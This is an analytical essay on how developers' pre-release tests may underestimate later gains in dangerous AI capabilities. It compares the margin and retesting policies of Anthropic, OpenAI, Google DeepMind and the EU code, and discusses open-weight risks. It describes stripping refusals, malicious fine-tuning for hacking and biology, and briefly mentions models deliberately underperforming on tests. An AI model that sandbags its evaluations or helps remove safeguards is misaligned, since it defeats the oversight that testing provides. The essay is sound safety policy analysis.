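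In 2024, Eli Lifland and Joel Becker tried to estimate how quickly gains from new techniques accumulate for an existing model, as part of work on risk assessment at SaferAI. They looked for a trend over time in Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gains, which express an improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have the same effect. The trend matters most for open or stolen models, whose users can keep adding new techniques to the same weights. Lifland and Becker produced only very rough estimates, warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and on benchmarks that relate directly to dangerous abilities.

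Later researchers have supplied some of this evidence for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues added to a coding scaffold step by step, and UK AISI tried larger token budgets on hacking tasks. But each compared its setups at about the same time. To measure what Lifland and Becker wanted to know, someone would have to retest one fixed model every few months with the best public methods available at the time, including fine-tuning.

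### How much ability is left unused?

The size of a sensible margin depends on how much ability released models have that nobody has yet elicited, and people who work on AI safety disagree about this. Some think there is a lot. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, almost nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Companies now move on to the next model so quickly that they spend little time on the current one, and outsiders pay far more attention to the newest models than to old ones. On this view, a model could pass a danger threshold long before any test detects it. To rule this out, a tester would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who works on the model over the following years.

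Sceptics ask for an example of a useful task that current models could do but that nobody has got them to do. They find that when models fail at difficult programming, the cause usually seems to be weak reasoning rather than a poor prompt. Developers now train models by trial and error on long tasks with checkable answers, which draws out much of the ability that clever prompting once revealed. METR's small gain from scaffolds in 2024 fits this view, as does its 2026 finding that Claude Code and Codex were no better than its general scaffolds.

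The sceptics generally leave out gains that require enormous computation because they consider such gains impractical. That was more reasonable before AISI's study of hacking tasks, in which even the longest runs cost only about $10 on average, too little to deter a criminal.

Both sides can point to good evidence because they tend to have different tasks in mind. Developers earn a lot of money from coding and have trained their models heavily for it, so outsiders have found little to add on familiar coding tasks. Outsiders have found much more to add on tasks that developers had neglected or that the standard scaffold handled badly, as when it deleted a model's memory of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Anthropic blamed missing scaffolding for many of the mistakes Claude made when it ran a small shop in 2025. A developer should therefore allow less for later gains in abilities it has trained and sells,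 and more in those it has deliberately left untrained, which often include dangerous ones. Hacking is becoming an exception, because training that improves coding also improves hacking.

A fair test of the disagreement would check whether last year's best model, with all the help anyone can give it, can match this year's. On ARC-AGI-2, Land's scaffold closed about half the gap in points between GPT-5.2 and the score Claude Opus 5 reached five months later without a scaffold. If that were typical, a developer could treat a good outside scaffold as equivalent to a few months of progress, but this is a single benchmark of puzzles whose answers a program can partly check.

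### What developers and the EU require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that describes how they test for dangerous abilities, but none of these policies now gives a figure for how much a pre-release estimate should allow for later gains. Neither does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign voluntarily and use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

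| Policy | Elicitation | Margin | Does a higher outside score trigger a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Computation worth 1% of training | Sixfold buffer | No, but a retest every three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Match realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning and no refusals | Headroom, no figure | No, but a retest after six months |
| Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.4 (2026) | No method specified | None specified | No, but a general report every three to six months |
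| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Best available scaffolds and settings, few refusals | No figure | Not automatically |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Suitable scaffolds and other aids | Alert level below the danger level, no figure | Not automatically |
| EU code (2025) | State of the art, at least matching likely attackers | Required, no figure | Yes, if it undermines the developer's safety case |

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies to have published a numerical buffer and then given it up. It measured the buffer in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a factor of six below the dangerous level. Version 2.0 of its scaling policy, in October 2024, replaced the buffer and the 1% rule with general requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in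 its list of changes that specific methods go out of date and that the science was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

Anthropic had already had trouble following its own rules. In a review from October 2024, which it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let its staff improve their elicitation, so it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

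Even if fully maintained, the sixfold buffer might have been too small. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks that suited them. One such enhancement could use up nearly the whole buffer, which also had to cover any growth in the model's training between tests. The comparison is rough, because a gain on one benchmark is not the same as a gain in general ability. Still, it suggests that Anthropic was right to doubt the sixfold figure, though dropping it left outsiders with nothing to check.

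Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had the most detailed elicitation rules of any version. It required Anthropic to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It allowed headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. The headroom covered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large custom infrastructure. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how far elicitation would improve before the next round of testing, and conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

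Two of the rules in version 2.2 partly served as a margin. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. After six months of new elicitation methods, it also had to retest existing models, even if no one had published a higher score, and consider any available findings from outside evaluators. An outside team that got a much better result could therefore expect Anthropic to consider it within about six months.

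Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. Version 3.1, which followed in April, contains no rules on how to elicit a model's abilities and no margin for later gains. Anthropic instead recommends that all leading developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone, because if one company paused while others went ahead, the world could become less safe. It does commit to publishing Risk Reports, which must include capability tests and cover every model it has released to the public.

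Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If outsiders make an old model much more capable, that is not a new release, so their result could wait for the next report. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

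Of the developers' policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to stating the problem. It describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate everything the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. OpenAI says it takes the remaining uncertainty into account but does not explain how. It watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", so a higher outside score could lead to a new assessment if OpenAI decided one was needed.

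OpenAI asks for an upper estimate only when a model might be deliberately underperforming on tests. The company must then either find a way to overcome the underperformance or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The same logic would apply to a model that underperforms because of a bad scaffold, but OpenAI's rule does not cover that case. OpenAI has also drawn cautious conclusions from uncertain evidence. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest danger level for hacking. A rule that requires the company to show a model is safe can replace a numerical margin, provided the company applies it even when the evidence is inconvenient.

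Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert levels, which are meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The first version, in May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped those numbers but kept the alert levels. It said that if fast progress made the buffer too small, it might adjust the levels or test more often. It later tested more often with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

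The EU's code, published in July 2025, is the only one of these documents that requires a margin to reflect past mistakes. Developers that sign its safety chapter must allow for improvements in a model after assessment, for under-elicitation, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose earlier scores outsiders had often exceeded would therefore need a wider margin than one whose scores had proved accurate. Signatories must also give independent evaluators adequate free access to their models after release, which makes it more likely that someone will get a higher score.

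Signatories to the code must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. One of the code's examples is a development showing that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, which could include a much higher outside score on a relevant test. They must update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months regardless. The weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether a score is relevant. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the code and Californian law, and said in it that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

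### Models that cannot be recalled

All of these retesting rules depend on the developer being able to act on the results. If a company finds that a model it hosts is more dangerous than it thought, it can add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to replace a released model with a weaker one if it could not protect the original adequately. A company that has published the weights can do none of this, because anyone may have a copy.

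Users of open weights can also fine-tune a model freely, and removing its refusals is usually cheap. Anthropic noted that passing its safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights. Wei and colleagues got a relative gain of over 40% by fine-tuning an open model on hacking puzzles. The same gain would raise the score in the worked example from 30% to at least 42%. Adding Naptime's gain would raise it to 65%, although the two improvements might overlap.

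OpenAI tried to measure such gains before it released its open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag puzzles in a coding environment.

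The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service and had judged below its "High" danger level in both areas. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology, but would not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better basis for a decision than adding another model's past gain to the estimate. OpenAI measured the improvement on the model it was about to release, and few attackers have as much experience of reinforcement learning as its staff. But the result covers only two areas and the methods of mid-2025. It also depends on the comparison with o3, so a score below o3's would be less reassuring if OpenAI's tests had underestimated o3.

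The allowance for a hosted model has to cover the months until the next test, but for an open-weight model it has to cover the whole period in which the model is still the best one an attacker can use without being watched. An attacker may have reason to stay with an old open model after a better one is released, because the better one may be a hosted model that refuses dangerous requests and whose developer watches for misuse. This weakens the strongest argument against a much larger allowance for open weights, which is that attackers will move on to newer models, as outside teams seem to do within about nine months.
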